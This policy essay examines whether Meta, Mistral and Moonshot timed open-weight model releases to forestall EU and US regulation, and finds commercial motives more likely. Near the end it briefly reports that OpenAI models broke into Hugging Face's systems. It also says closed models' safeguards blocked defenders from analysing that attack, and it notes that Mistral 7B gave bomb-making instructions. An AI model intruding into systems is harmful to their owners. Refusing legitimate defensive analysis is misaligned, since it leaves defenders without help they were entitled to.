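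The label would not have gained Meta very much, either. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, and Meta put the training of Llama 3.1 405B at about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the level at which regulators presume such a risk. Smaller Llama models fell under the threshold, but the Commission has since taken the position that a licence that limits the number of users is not free and open-source. Meta kept its 700-million clause, which would rule out the exemption under that position.

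Meta may well have hoped the label would help in Brussels, but nobody seems to have produced a statement from inside the company saying so, and the timing that the commenter found suspicious also fits the launch of Llama 2. Even if the theory is right, claiming an exemption is a different strategy from a fait accompli. An exemption depends on regulators accepting the developer's claim, which the Commission in effect refused to do, whereas published weights circulate without their approval.

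### Europeans without a licence

Starting with Llama 3.2 in September 2024, Meta excluded some Europeans from the licence for its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the licence for these models from any person domiciled in the European Union and any company with its principal place of business there.

The Open Source Initiative overstated the exclusion when it described it as shutting everyone in the EU out of the model without explanation. According to Meta's FAQ, Europeans may use products that others build on the multimodal models. A company based elsewhere may sell such a product in Europe and even have its European staff work on it. Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* attributes the exclusion to concerns about complying with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

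A developer trying to entrench its models before European rules took hold would instead get them into as many European companies as possible. Withholding them can still be a political move. In the same month, Meta signed an open letter that complained of inconsistent EU regulation and emphasized open-source and multimodal models. GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* quotes Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute, noting that none of the other big AI companies had signed. A company that argues Europe will miss out on new models has a stronger case if Europe is visibly missing out on one. This is closer to coercion than to a fait accompli, because the pressure comes from models Meta has yet to release there.

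In July 2025 Meta also refused to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI" and that the code went far beyond the AI Act, according to ITPro's *Meta isn’t playing ball with the EU on the AI Act*.

### The closed turn

Later that July, Zuckerberg published a blog post on "personal superintelligence", his name for highly capable AI that works for individuals. He wrote that Meta would have to be careful about which models it open-sourced because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Nolan, reporting for Fortune, took this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less.

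In December, Bloomberg Law's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that a new model codenamed Avocado might be closed so that Meta could control it tightly and sell access. Zuckerberg was steering the company towards a model that customers pay to use. The safety explanation he had given in July may have been sincere, but the insiders described a plan to make money.

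Meta released Muse Spark, the first model from its new Superintelligence Labs, on 8 April 2026 and kept its weights private. It offered the model through its own apps and gave a few partners a preview through an API, an arrangement Fortune (2026) judged even more proprietary than its rivals' paid models. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) noted that the Llama family had met a middling reception from users and on independent rankings. Muse Spark was Meta's first model in a year, and *Life After Llama*, a newsletter article from DeepLearning.AI, reported that it did well on some health and multimodal tests but fell short in coding. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would include open models later.

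### The return in August and October 2026

On 10 August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of open-weight models distilled from Muse Spark and small enough for a laptop. It also promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model on the market. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) describes the release and the promise as part of a campaign that also included press interviews and an essay of about 6,500 words. Zuckerberg had presented the same themes in the Wall Street Journal on 28 July, in *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026).

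The licence changed too. Muse Glimmer came under Apache 2.0, an open-source licence that allows commercial use and redistribution, according to the hosting company Baseten. Meta's developer site calls the model "open-weight" rather than "open source". Meta dropped the "open source" label there just as it adopted a licence that might have qualified the model for the European exemption, an odd choice if the label had mainly been a way to claim that exemption.

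Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. According to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*, it has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time, and two high-end Apple desktop computers can run it together. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called it the most capable American open-weight model so far. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* reports that Meta said it had given the model extra safety training because outsiders can modify open weights, and that the model had met the company's release criteria.

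Three days earlier, Meta had unveiled Wonder and Wonder Full, closed models that it compared with the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The Straits Times' *Meta unveils new ‘open’ AI model to rival Chinese competition* also notes an unusual partnership between Meta and Apple to make Muse Spark Open run well on Apple's M5 Ultra chips. Two years before, Zuckerberg had cited Apple's control over Meta's products as a main reason for opening Llama.

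### What the August essay asks of governments

Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone* is Zuckerberg's fullest statement on regulation. His central idea is that safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that courts would become less fair if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, but fairer if everyone had one. He applies the same reasoning to hackers, businesses and governments, and concludes that the danger is that a few institutions will hold the best AI.

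He calls government policy necessary and wants to keep export controls on chips, which he says have slowed foreign labs. He proposes that leading labs give the government early versions of new models during training, so that officials can fix weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets access. He also wants independent oversight, and says that Meta's board will approve the company's release criteria and review whether each release meets them. But he warns that any policy that slows American releases, even by a month, could endanger American leadership, because he thinks a two-month lead is already very valuable. He therefore prefers close cooperation to a fixed review period, though he grants that taking more time may make a release safer when American labs are further ahead.

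He says that the open ecosystem is strong and that "it would be a mistake to restrict it". He argues that a ban on foreign open models would leave people with worse AI and centralise the technology. He also does not believe that restricting access to these models is "an effective solution". This could be read as a claim of futility, but he does not write that the models have spread too far for a ban to work.

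He comes closest to arguing that control is impossible when he discusses biological and chemical weapons. He expects governments to find it "easier to regulate and control physical components than the spread of knowledge", and recommends that they concentrate on the production and distribution of dangerous materials. He is proposing to move the rules to something officials can reach, rather than telling them to give up. He also warns against restricting capabilities "especially if other nations pursue less restrictive paths", which makes the value of an American restriction depend on what other countries do.

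Two of his proposals fit badly with open weights. He writes that labs should work with law enforcement to identify people who misuse their systems, but Meta says in its FAQ that it has no access to what people type into Llama models they run themselves. He also proposes that if examples of biological harm begin to appear, "we should adjust our strategy". If the harm came from weights already published, Meta could adjust only its next release.

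In much of the rest, Zuckerberg asks for the government's help. He argues that American labs face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones, and that US policy must reduce them if American open models are to lead. He also defends distillation, on the principle that anyone may learn from what they can observe. This set Meta against OpenAI and Anthropic, which had lobbied the US government for help against large-scale distillation, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026). Meta resembles the companies in Pollman and Barry's account, for which changing the law is part of the business plan. Meta needs officials to act in its favour, and a release that left them with nothing to decide would not achieve that.

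### The case that Meta meant to forestall rules

A case that Meta meant to foreclose regulation would begin with what it knew. After March 2023 it could not plausibly believe that published weights would stay contained. In June two senators told it in writing that a released model stays available forever, and mentioned that Congress was considering legislation. Six weeks later Meta published a better model on far looser terms. Its chief executive then wrote in a letter that he wanted Llama to become the industry standard, and legislators hesitate to restrict a technology that an entire industry depends on. He also told Washington in the letter that closing models would not work. When Meta returned to open weights in 2026, it combined the release and the political campaign into a single event.

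This suspicion is reasonable, and nobody can rule it out, but it establishes only that Meta foresaw the effect on regulation, not that Meta wanted it. Meta's ambition to set a standard leaves the same question open. A standard makes a rule politically difficult, but companies have always wanted their products to become standards, because customers who have built on a product are unlikely to leave.

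Zuckerberg openly opposes restrictions and explains why he publishes weights, but he has not said in any public statement about these releases that he publishes so that a restriction will come too late, which would be close to what Zimmermann wrote about PGP. That silence proves little, but reporters do not seem to have found an internal message that ties a release to a pending rule either. The people who spoke to Bloomberg Law talked about revenue. Lawsuits over Meta's training data have made some internal messages public, and more may follow.

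The timing of Meta's releases does little to support the suspicion. A company needs months to train and test a large model, so Meta must have been well on its way to Llama 2 before the senators wrote. Llama 3.1 came out eleven days after the EU published the final text of the AI Act, too late to influence it. California's legislature was then considering a safety bill for the most expensive models, Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. But Meta was releasing new versions of Llama every few months around that time, and there is no sign that it rushed the way Zimmermann did.

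The August 2026 launch is the only time Meta clearly matched a release to a political argument. The model it released that day was a small one for laptops, which a rule aimed at the most capable systems would hardly have affected. The release was a good way to get attention for an essay, but it would have been nearly useless for putting powerful weights beyond the reach of the law.

### The commercial explanation

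The commercial case explains more of the details. Meta earned its money from advertising, not from selling access to models, so a free Llama cost it little revenue and weakened companies that depended on such sales. Outside developers improved the model and its tools at their own expense. The licence kept out the largest competitors, and the naming rules meant that every derivative advertised Llama. Zuckerberg made almost all of these points in his 2024 letter, and he had no obvious reason to invent self-interested motives.

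Zuckerberg's reason for openness, that Meta does not sell access to its models, also predicted when Meta would stop releasing weights. The reason no longer applied once Meta wanted a model that customers would pay for, and Muse Spark came out closed. If Meta had published weights mainly to settle the question of regulation, stopping then would have been awkward. The Llama releases may have made some rules futile, but they did not protect Muse Spark from a rule on new models.

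Meta's move to closed models has other possible explanations. Meta may have judged its newer models too dangerous to publish, as Zuckerberg suggested in July 2025. But it opened a version of Muse Spark six months after the closed launch, a short time to resolve such a serious worry, even with the extra safety training it reported. Alternatively, the Llama releases may have already served a political purpose, so Meta could stop. That makes it hard to explain why Zuckerberg was still warning against restrictions in August 2026.

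Meta's return to open weights also needs explaining, since by then it was selling model access and could lose sales to its own free weights. Nolan suggests that Meta was trying to reassure investors and regain momentum after its models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Chinese developers dominated open-weight models, which left room for an American company to lead that market. Nolan also expects that openness will give Meta "a political argument for user and government support". So politics probably did play a part in 2026, but mostly because Meta hoped to win favour with the US government, which wanted an American alternative to Chinese models.

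Meta's October launches suggest that its commitment to open weights is now limited. It announced Wonder and kept it closed, then released the weights of a less advanced model three days later. A developer that wanted to make rules on frontier AI pointless would have released Wonder's weights.

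## Mistral and the negotiation of the EU AI Act

Few of Meta's releases came near the time of a decision on a rule that would have applied to them. But Mistral AI, a Paris start-up, published two open-weight models in autumn 2023 while lobbying against a pending European rule on such models. Its releases should therefore be a better test than Meta's of whether timing can reveal purpose.

### Rules for models or rules for uses

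The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act focused on how people use AI and contained nothing on foundation models, the large models that companies train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) describes how these models came to be included. In 2022 the member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, added duties for some general-purpose AI, at first under a French presidency. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament went further and in June 2023 proposed obligations for every foundation model, whatever its risk. By late October the negotiators seemed to be settling on a tiered approach, with strict duties only for the most powerful models, most of which came from outside Europe.

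In November the dispute was whether a model's developer should have any binding duties, or whether the law should apply only to companies that put the model to a risky use. The choice matters a great deal to open-weight developers because a law on models could make them test and document a model before they publish it, whereas they would have almost no duties under a law on uses once people had downloaded the model.

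### Cédric O and the Brussels office

Arthur Mensch, a former DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who came from Meta. Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022, also co-founded the company. He held his shares through a consulting firm and advised Mistral on public affairs until February 2024, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 45* (2026), the record of a parliamentary hearing.

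Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels over the summer of 2023 and put O in charge of EU relations, according to *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023), a statement by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy. Mistral's representatives met the head of the Commission's digital department little more than two months after the company was founded, according to the group's longer account (Corporate Europe Observatory, 2024). Mistral had 22 employees at the time of the negotiations.

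O also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that the Act would endanger Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. As a minister in 2022 he had said, "we need more regulation." France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former colleagues in government, and some French senators criticised his new role. Mensch and O both sat on the French government's advisory committee on generative AI.

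In October, O said in an interview quoted by VentureBeat that the Act "could kill Mistral" or let it grow, depending on its final form. His argument was about the company's survival and would have been the same if Mistral had kept all its weights private.

### From the walkout to the deal

The talks broke down at a technical meeting, probably on Friday 10 November, when France, Germany and Italy turned against any binding rules on foundation models and Parliament's representatives left early. Taylor Wessing dates the meeting to 9 November, but Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the Parliament, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, the following Wednesday that he and his colleagues had left the room "last Friday". Zenner said he would have given the Act a 10% chance at best as he walked out, but had raised that to even odds by the time of the interview.

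On 18 November France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, which Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI* summarises. The governments held that the risks lie in how people apply AI, so the law should concentrate on general-purpose systems and their uses. Developers of foundation models would instead follow a code of conduct and publish technical data sheets covering the model, its intended uses and the results of bias studies. There would be no sanctions at first, and later only for repeated breaches. An unnamed Parliament official said, "This is a declaration of war," according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023).

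The governments called this "mandatory self-regulation". In *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act*, Bareis (2023) asked how a rule could be mandatory if nobody enforces it. Bareis also objected that the plan would shift compliance costs from a few developers to the thousands of small firms and public agencies that adapt their models.

The Commission offered a compromise on 19 November that kept the tiers but softened the duties, with non-binding codes of practice and no mention of sanctions. The deadlock continued. On 27 November Parliament's negotiators said they could accept a code of conduct, provided the riskiest models had binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing. The Spanish presidency, which spoke for the Council, replied that it did not intend to go beyond codes, according to Agence Europe's *‘AI Act’, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*.

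The last round of talks began on Wednesday 6 December and ran for 22 hours before a break. IAPP (2023) reported that by early Thursday the negotiators had provisional terms for general-purpose models and were still divided mainly over police use of AI. They resumed at nine on Friday morning and announced a deal late that night. Bloomberg reported the agreement at 1:05 a.m. on Saturday, Brussels time (Deutsch, 2023).

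### Mistral 7B and Mixtral

Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, on 27 September 2023, six weeks before the walkout. It announced the model on social media with only a magnet link, which opens a torrent that downloaders share with one another without a central host. The model had 7 billion parameters and an Apache 2.0 licence. In the accompanying post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), Mistral AI wrote that it was already training much larger models and promised more releases "this fall".

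Mistral released Mixtral 8x7B on Friday 8 December, again by posting only a torrent link. According to the newsletter Interconnects, AI researchers in San Francisco woke up to it that day. San Francisco is nine hours behind Brussels, so Mistral probably posted the link by late afternoon Brussels time, either during the final session or shortly before it.

The way Mistral released the model is suspicious to anyone looking for a fait accompli. The model came without the official code needed to run it in standard software, and outsiders spent the weekend working out how to test it. Zimmermann's PGP code was clumsy too, because he was rushing to release it before a bill could pass. Mistral also distributed the model by torrent, so no hosting site could take the file down.

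The timing, however, suggests otherwise. Negotiators had settled the terms on general-purpose models the day before Mixtral's release, so the release came too late to influence them. A compromise text from that first session already exempted free and open-source models with public parameters from most duties, according to Board Stewardship's *EU Policymakers Nail Down Rules For AI Models*, a second-hand summary of the talks. The IAPP also reported that, under the deal, the rules on general-purpose AI would apply only a year after the Act came into force, so Mistral could have published Mixtral in January or June with the same legal result.

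Mistral had also planned a release for around this time since before the dispute began. In a spring 2023 pitch to investors, later reposted as *Mistral.AI Strategic Memo* (2024), the founders wrote that at the end of the year they would train models able to beat ChatGPT 3.5, and that they would open-source part of the family. When Mixtral came out, Mistral reported that the model outperformed GPT-3.5 on most benchmarks.

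Mistral had clear commercial reasons for choosing that week. Google had launched Gemini on the Wednesday with a polished video that critics soon attacked as staged. VentureBeat (2023) reported how well Mistral's plain link was received by contrast, and Willison, in *Mixtral of experts*, called the link "a neat marketing trick" that the company had used before. Thousands of AI researchers were about to gather in New Orleans for NeurIPS. On Monday, 11 December, Mistral published a full description of the model, announced a large funding round and opened a paid service. Its best model at the time, Mistral Medium, was available only through that service, so the free release of Mixtral also advertised something the company was selling.

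### "We cannot regulate an engine"

Mensch argued against the rule on the grounds that the people who build applications should be responsible for safety. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that in early October he described Mistral's models "almost as a programming language", which people can use to make either malware or ordinary software. He accepted that model companies should give application builders tools for safety. In a statement that Willison (2023) quoted on 16 November, soon after the walkout, he wrote that "we cannot regulate an engine devoid of usage". He argued that governments ban malware and strengthen networks but do not regulate the C language in which someone might write the malware.

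The comparison with C fails in one important respect, because C does not teach anyone to build a bomb, while Mistral 7B would give detailed instructions that Meta's, OpenAI's and Google's models refused to give. 404 Media found that it would also explain how to make crack and discuss the benefits of ethnic cleansing. Mensch told Sifted that this "was not a mistake". He thought it best to build a model that can answer anything and then tell it what it may not answer. But when someone runs the weights at home, there is no application maker to add those instructions, and Mensch's division of labour does not cover this case.

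Mistral argued in its September post that openness makes AI safer because public bodies and companies can inspect open models for flaws and users can set their own guardrails. This is a reason to allow open models, but it does not explain why developers should be exempt from a duty to test them before release. Mensch seems to have thought the danger was too small to justify such a duty, and TIME reported in 2024 that he opposed limits on sharing models freely.

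Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha also argued that heavy rules on models would leave Europe dependent on American companies, and officials repeated the point. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, said that if Europe had the best regulation but no European companies, "we haven't won much". The argument depends on how much the rules would have cost European companies. The tiers were designed to address this, since the strictest duties would have fallen on companies far larger than Mistral.

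Mensch opposed the rule because he thought it aimed at the wrong thing. He did not argue in either statement that it was pointless because Mistral 7B was already on thousands of computers. That argument would have helped him little, since the negotiators were writing duties for future models as well as existing ones.

### What the Act gave open models

The final Act puts binding duties on the developers of general-purpose models. Every developer must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training content. Developers must also write technical documentation for regulators and give information to the companies that build on their models. The Act exempts open-source models from the last two duties if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model and the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use.

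The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. Their developers must evaluate and adversarially test them, manage the risks and monitor serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Regulators presume systemic risk when a model's training computation exceeds the Act's threshold, and they can also find it on other grounds. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, cites this limit on the exemption in arguing that Europe needs no new law for highly capable open models because the Act already covers them.

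The threshold mattered more to Mistral in 2023 than the exemption. The exemption spared it some paperwork, but the threshold spared it all the safety duties, and would have done the same for a closed model of that size. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, GPT-4 was then the only system in the world above the threshold. Within days of the deal, Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, published the opposing view that the Act should have required attack-testing and built-in safeguards for all foundation models.

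Mistral lost on principle. It had opposed regulating models and lobbied against the tiered approach, but the final deal included both. The three governments had wanted a code without initial sanctions and got codes of practice, but as a way of meeting binding obligations. Mistral did much better in practice. The deal dropped most of what Parliament had proposed in June for all models, placed the heaviest duties on Mistral's largest competitor, and gave open-source models relief that closed ones did not get. Mensch told Le Monde that the Act was "perfectly manageable for us", though he still objected to rules that might make him disclose business secrets. President Macron was less satisfied and warned in the week after the deal that the rules could put European firms at a disadvantage, according to DailyAI's *The rise of the French AI startup, Mistral*.

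It is hard to say how much of this Mistral caused. Parliament had given up uniform rules by late October, before the three governments revolted. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, later said that Parliament had been right not to weaken the systemic-risk rules after "legitimate but strong lobbying from companies like Mistral", according to PYMNTS's *EU*. Mistral most plausibly influenced the lighter treatment of smaller models, because the French government pressed the company's argument when the whole law was at risk.

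### The Microsoft deal

On 26 February 2024, less than three months after the deal, Mistral announced Mistral Large, a flagship model whose weights it kept private. At the same time, Microsoft agreed to invest about 15 million euros and to sell the model through its cloud service, Azure. *Mistral AI Extends Its Portfolio* notes that the other new model, Mistral Small, was also closed.

Members of the European Parliament felt deceived. Kim van Sparrentak, who had worked on the Act, told Reuters that the story about European champions seemed to have been "a front for an American-influenced big tech lobby" (Coulter and Thomas, 2024). A finance ministry official replied that the French government had not known of the partnership during the negotiations. Mensch said that Mistral remained an independent European company and that the agreement was one of several reselling deals.

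Two weeks later, Corporate Europe Observatory made the charge at greater length, arguing that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha had "tipped the scales" and that the big American tech companies eased off their own lobbying towards the end because Mistral was doing their "dirty work". Green members of the Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front. In June, *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had described "some months of work" on the investment, which means the companies were in talks during part of the period when Mistral was lobbying.

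The overlap makes it reasonable to ask what Mistral told officials about its talks with Microsoft, but it doesn't show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Opposing rules on models served Mistral's own interests, and O was organising against the Act by the summer. The outcome also suited Mistral better than Microsoft, whose main AI partner, OpenAI, had made the only model that the strictest rules covered. A rule on uses alone would have helped both companies, which is enough to explain why their lobbying was similar.

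Corporate Europe Observatory's accusation is about meetings, dinners and a former minister's contacts, and has little to do with open weights. If all of it is true, Mistral obtained a weaker law through privileged access to people who could have refused, and its published models helped only by showing that Europe had a company worth protecting.

### Mistral's position in 2025 and 2026

Mistral has continued to criticise the Act without treating it as unworkable. In March 2025 Mensch called it premature and too focused on technology, but "in a workable state", and said Europe's fragmented market was a larger problem, according to Bertuzzi (2025). Four months later, just before the duties on general-purpose models took effect, Mistral signed an open letter with Airbus, ASML and other companies asking the Commission to pause the Act for two years. They argued that companies needed time to comply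 and that the rules needed simplifying, according to MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025). In a 2026 policy playbook, Mistral AI again complained of overlapping regulations and legal uncertainty.

All of this is open lobbying. A company would have little reason to sign a letter if it thought publishing its weights had already put it beyond the rule's reach.

Over the same period Mistral moved back towards openness. Fortune (2025) reported in March that Mensch was strengthening his commitment to open source. In December Mistral released Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0. Mistral AI's *Introducing Mistral 3* (2025) describes it as the company's most capable model to date. The model has 675 billion parameters, 41 billion of them active at a time. If its training passed the systemic-risk threshold, the open licence does not exempt it from any of the safety duties.

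By then Mistral had found other ways to make money from models it gives away. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company earns its revenue by hosting models for customers and building software and services on top of them. It was aiming for a billion euros by the end of the year. Customers can also run the models on their own machines, which appeals to companies and governments that want to keep sensitive data in-house, according to TIME (2026).

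### Lobbying and release

The releaser's own words are the most informative of the four tests of intent in Mistral's case, because its founders explained their reasons before they had released anything. They did so in a memo to investors, from whom they had little reason to hide a commercial motive. The founders listed openness among the company's "early differentiators". Openness would set Mistral apart from OpenAI, help it hire sought-after researchers, build a community of developers around the brand and bring in business. They planned to keep "the strongest and most specialised models" for paying customers. The memo does not mention publishing models before a law could stop them.

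The investor pitch is not a perfect guide to what followed. The founders also promised investors that they would release models in careful stages, after a "red team" had looked for bad behaviour, but then published Mistral 7B with no moderation. Founders are also unlikely to admit to a plan against regulators in an investor pitch. Yet Mensch gave much the same explanation under oath three years later. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026), he told the inquiry that publishing models was a technique of decentralisation and of displacing established players, by which he meant other companies.

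At his own hearing the next day, O came closer to arguing that regulation is futile, telling the deputies that it will unfortunately always arrive too late. But he was arguing that Europe needs strong technology companies of its own to defend its values, and he did not mention copies of model weights.

The dates of the final talks suggest that the timing of the releases was more likely coincidental than deliberate, and commercial motives are enough to explain both. Mistral's behavior after its incentives changed is harder to interpret, because closing its flagship within three months of getting an acceptable law could look suspicious. Most of that suspicion is answered by the memo, which shows that Mistral had planned from the start to hold back its best models, and by the fact that Mistral Medium was already closed in the week of the deal. The return to an open flagship in 2025 is also consistent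 with Mistral's income no longer depending on keeping the weights secret.

Mistral's releases had some political value. A start-up with a popular model could present itself as Europe's chance in AI, and without Mistral 7B its warnings about a lost champion would have carried less weight. The copies already in circulation gave it no leverage. The Act gives models already on the market extra time to comply, but a model released in December 2023 has the same deadline as one released a year later. The French government could have dropped its objections at any point before the deal, and the negotiators could then have adopted stricter rules for Mistral's next model.

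## Kimi K3, published under threat of restriction

Mistral released Mixtral after the negotiators had agreed on the terms that would cover it. The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI faced much more pressure over its language model Kimi K3. Between the day it announced the model and the day it published the weights, senior American officials accused the company of theft and threatened sanctions, and the Chinese government was reportedly considering export limits.

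### Eleven days in July

Moonshot announced K3 on Thursday 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Its 2.8 trillion parameters would make it the largest open-weight model available, according to SiliconANGLE's *China’s Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026). Until the weights were published, people could use K3 only through Moonshot, and developers could not inspect, modify or run it themselves, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Demand soon exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity, and on 19 July the company limited access.

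K3's test results started a political argument before anyone outside Moonshot had a copy of the weights. On 17 July David Sacks, an AI investor who advises the White House on technology, warned that the United States could lose the AI race and used K3 to support a hands-off approach to regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He was arguing that rules would slow American companies down, not that copies of the model had put the technology beyond control.

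On the same day, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should encourage open source. Some observers took this as a promise that open releases would continue. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, pointed out that Xi also called for "security and controllability", and concluded that Beijing had not decided how to balance openness and security.

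On 22 July three senior American officials made accusations against Moonshot on the social network X. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that Moonshot had distilled American models on a large scale, including Anthropic's Fable. According to *White House* (Stan, 2026), he also said Moonshot had used Nvidia GB300 chips, which the United States bars from sale to Chinese firms, in Thailand. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts a foreign company's purchases of American technology.

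Two days later, Uren (2026) reported in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Beijing was also considering export controls on new open-weight models. Moonshot's staff celebrated the launch that evening at a Beijing night club, under a screen that flashed slogans about K3 and its successor (The Wire China, *The Moonshot Moment*, 2026). About two days before the deadline, the model's Hugging Face page was still counting down to it (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3*, 2026).

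Moonshot published the weights on Monday 27 July, as promised. It also released a technical report and some of its infrastructure software, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry responded to the American accusations the same day, saying they had no evidence or legal basis.

### What the officials threatened to punish

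Bessent and Kratsios objected to how Moonshot had allegedly trained the model, not to its publishing the weights. Kratsios defended open models and legitimate distillation in the same set of posts. Axios inferred in *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) that the administration wanted grounds to act against Chinese companies without broadly restricting open weights.

Outside specialists doubted how much the alleged distillation explained K3's performance. Anthropic had said in February that Moonshot extracted 3.4 million outputs from its models, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt found signs that K3 had learned from an older Claude model. But he found no signs that it had learned from Anthropic's frontier models, according to Colville's *Moonshot, Revisited*. Dean Ball, the head of strategic futures at OpenAI, wrote that distillation could not explain away K3's performance.

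The threat therefore differed from the rules that Zimmermann and Mistral faced. Publishing the weights could not protect Moonshot from a penalty for copying Fable or using restricted chips. After 27 July the United States could still have sanctioned the company and cut it off from American suppliers and customers. People who already had the weights could have kept running K3, but that would not have helped Moonshot much.

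### Did Moonshot mean to forestall a rule?

Moonshot set the 27 July release date six days before Bessent's threat, so it cannot have chosen the date in response. It may still have expected US restrictions. The Commerce Department had considered blacklisting several Chinese AI labs in 2025, and in June 2026 an interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration held back that decision to avoid friction with Beijing.

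Moonshot's advance notice is better evidence against a fait accompli than the date itself. Zimmermann rushed PGP out, and Mistral posted its links without warning. Moonshot gave both governments eleven days' notice, and Beijing, which has authority over the company, could have used that time to stop the release. If Moonshot had wanted to escape a feared ban on publication, it would have done better to publish the weights on 16 July.

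Moonshot released Kimi K3 after the threat, knowing that officials might retaliate. This is some evidence of defiance, but the company had little reason to wait. A delay would not have undone the alleged copying, and it would have broken a public promise to developers. A company more worried about sanctions might still have offered to postpone in exchange for leniency. The release shows that the threat did not deter Moonshot, but it does not show that Moonshot wanted to make a rule useless.

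Moonshot's public statements mention no such aim. On release day, the company said that open weights make AI easier to obtain, encourage innovation, and give users more control over their data, according to Global Times' *China’s Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3*. It called a broad, open ecosystem "the best soil" for artificial general intelligence. Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download* reported that Moonshot had not publicly answered the American accusations. Its lawyers may have advised silence, which Zimmermann also had reason to keep, so the lack of a political statement is only weak evidence against such an aim.

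Remarks from before the dispute are more useful. Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, met three of Moonshot's senior researchers on 26 April, nearly three months before the accusations. One said that without free releases "no-one knows who we are". The researchers admitted their marketing colleagues leaned towards closed models, which could earn more, but they themselves thought progress in AI depends on openness and computing power. Asked whether Moonshot would publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, one answered "Yes, probably", then added that he wasn't sure. It seemed to Colville that they had given little thought to geopolitics. He also warned that the company was trying to charm a group of Western writers in a single one-hour meeting.

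Moonshot's history supports the researchers' commercial explanation. According to Webster and Xu's *Kimi’s Tightrope*, its first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open later generations. Moonshot has published the weights of its flagship models since Kimi K2 in July 2025. It also lacked the computing power to serve everyone who wanted K3, so it needed other companies to host the model. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* describes how openness let Moonshot benefit from other firms' computers.

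K3's licence requires large hosting companies to sign a contract with Moonshot, which Webster and Xu think makes the model easier for American officials to restrict. A developer trying to avoid regulation would hardly have added that condition. Moonshot very probably released K3 for commercial reasons, on a date it refused to move, rather than to forestall a rule.

### The letters and the private lobbying

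The clearest political campaign around K3 came from American companies. On 24 July a group that included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta published an open letter, which Microsoft hosts as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They argued that open weights let organisations use advanced AI without training a model or paying top prices for every task, keep the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands, and free customers from dependence on one supplier. They asked policymakers to fund computing power and shared training data, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They also defended distillation as a common technique, but accepted that unlawful copying called for targeted remedies.

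The signatories conceded that developers cannot control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. They presented this as a risk of openness and did not claim that it was too late to regulate. In response to the risk, they argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and a recent incident supported them. When OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, Hugging Face could not analyse the attack with closed frontier models because their safeguards blocked the material. According to Uren, it used the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.2 on its own hardware and did in hours what would usually take days.

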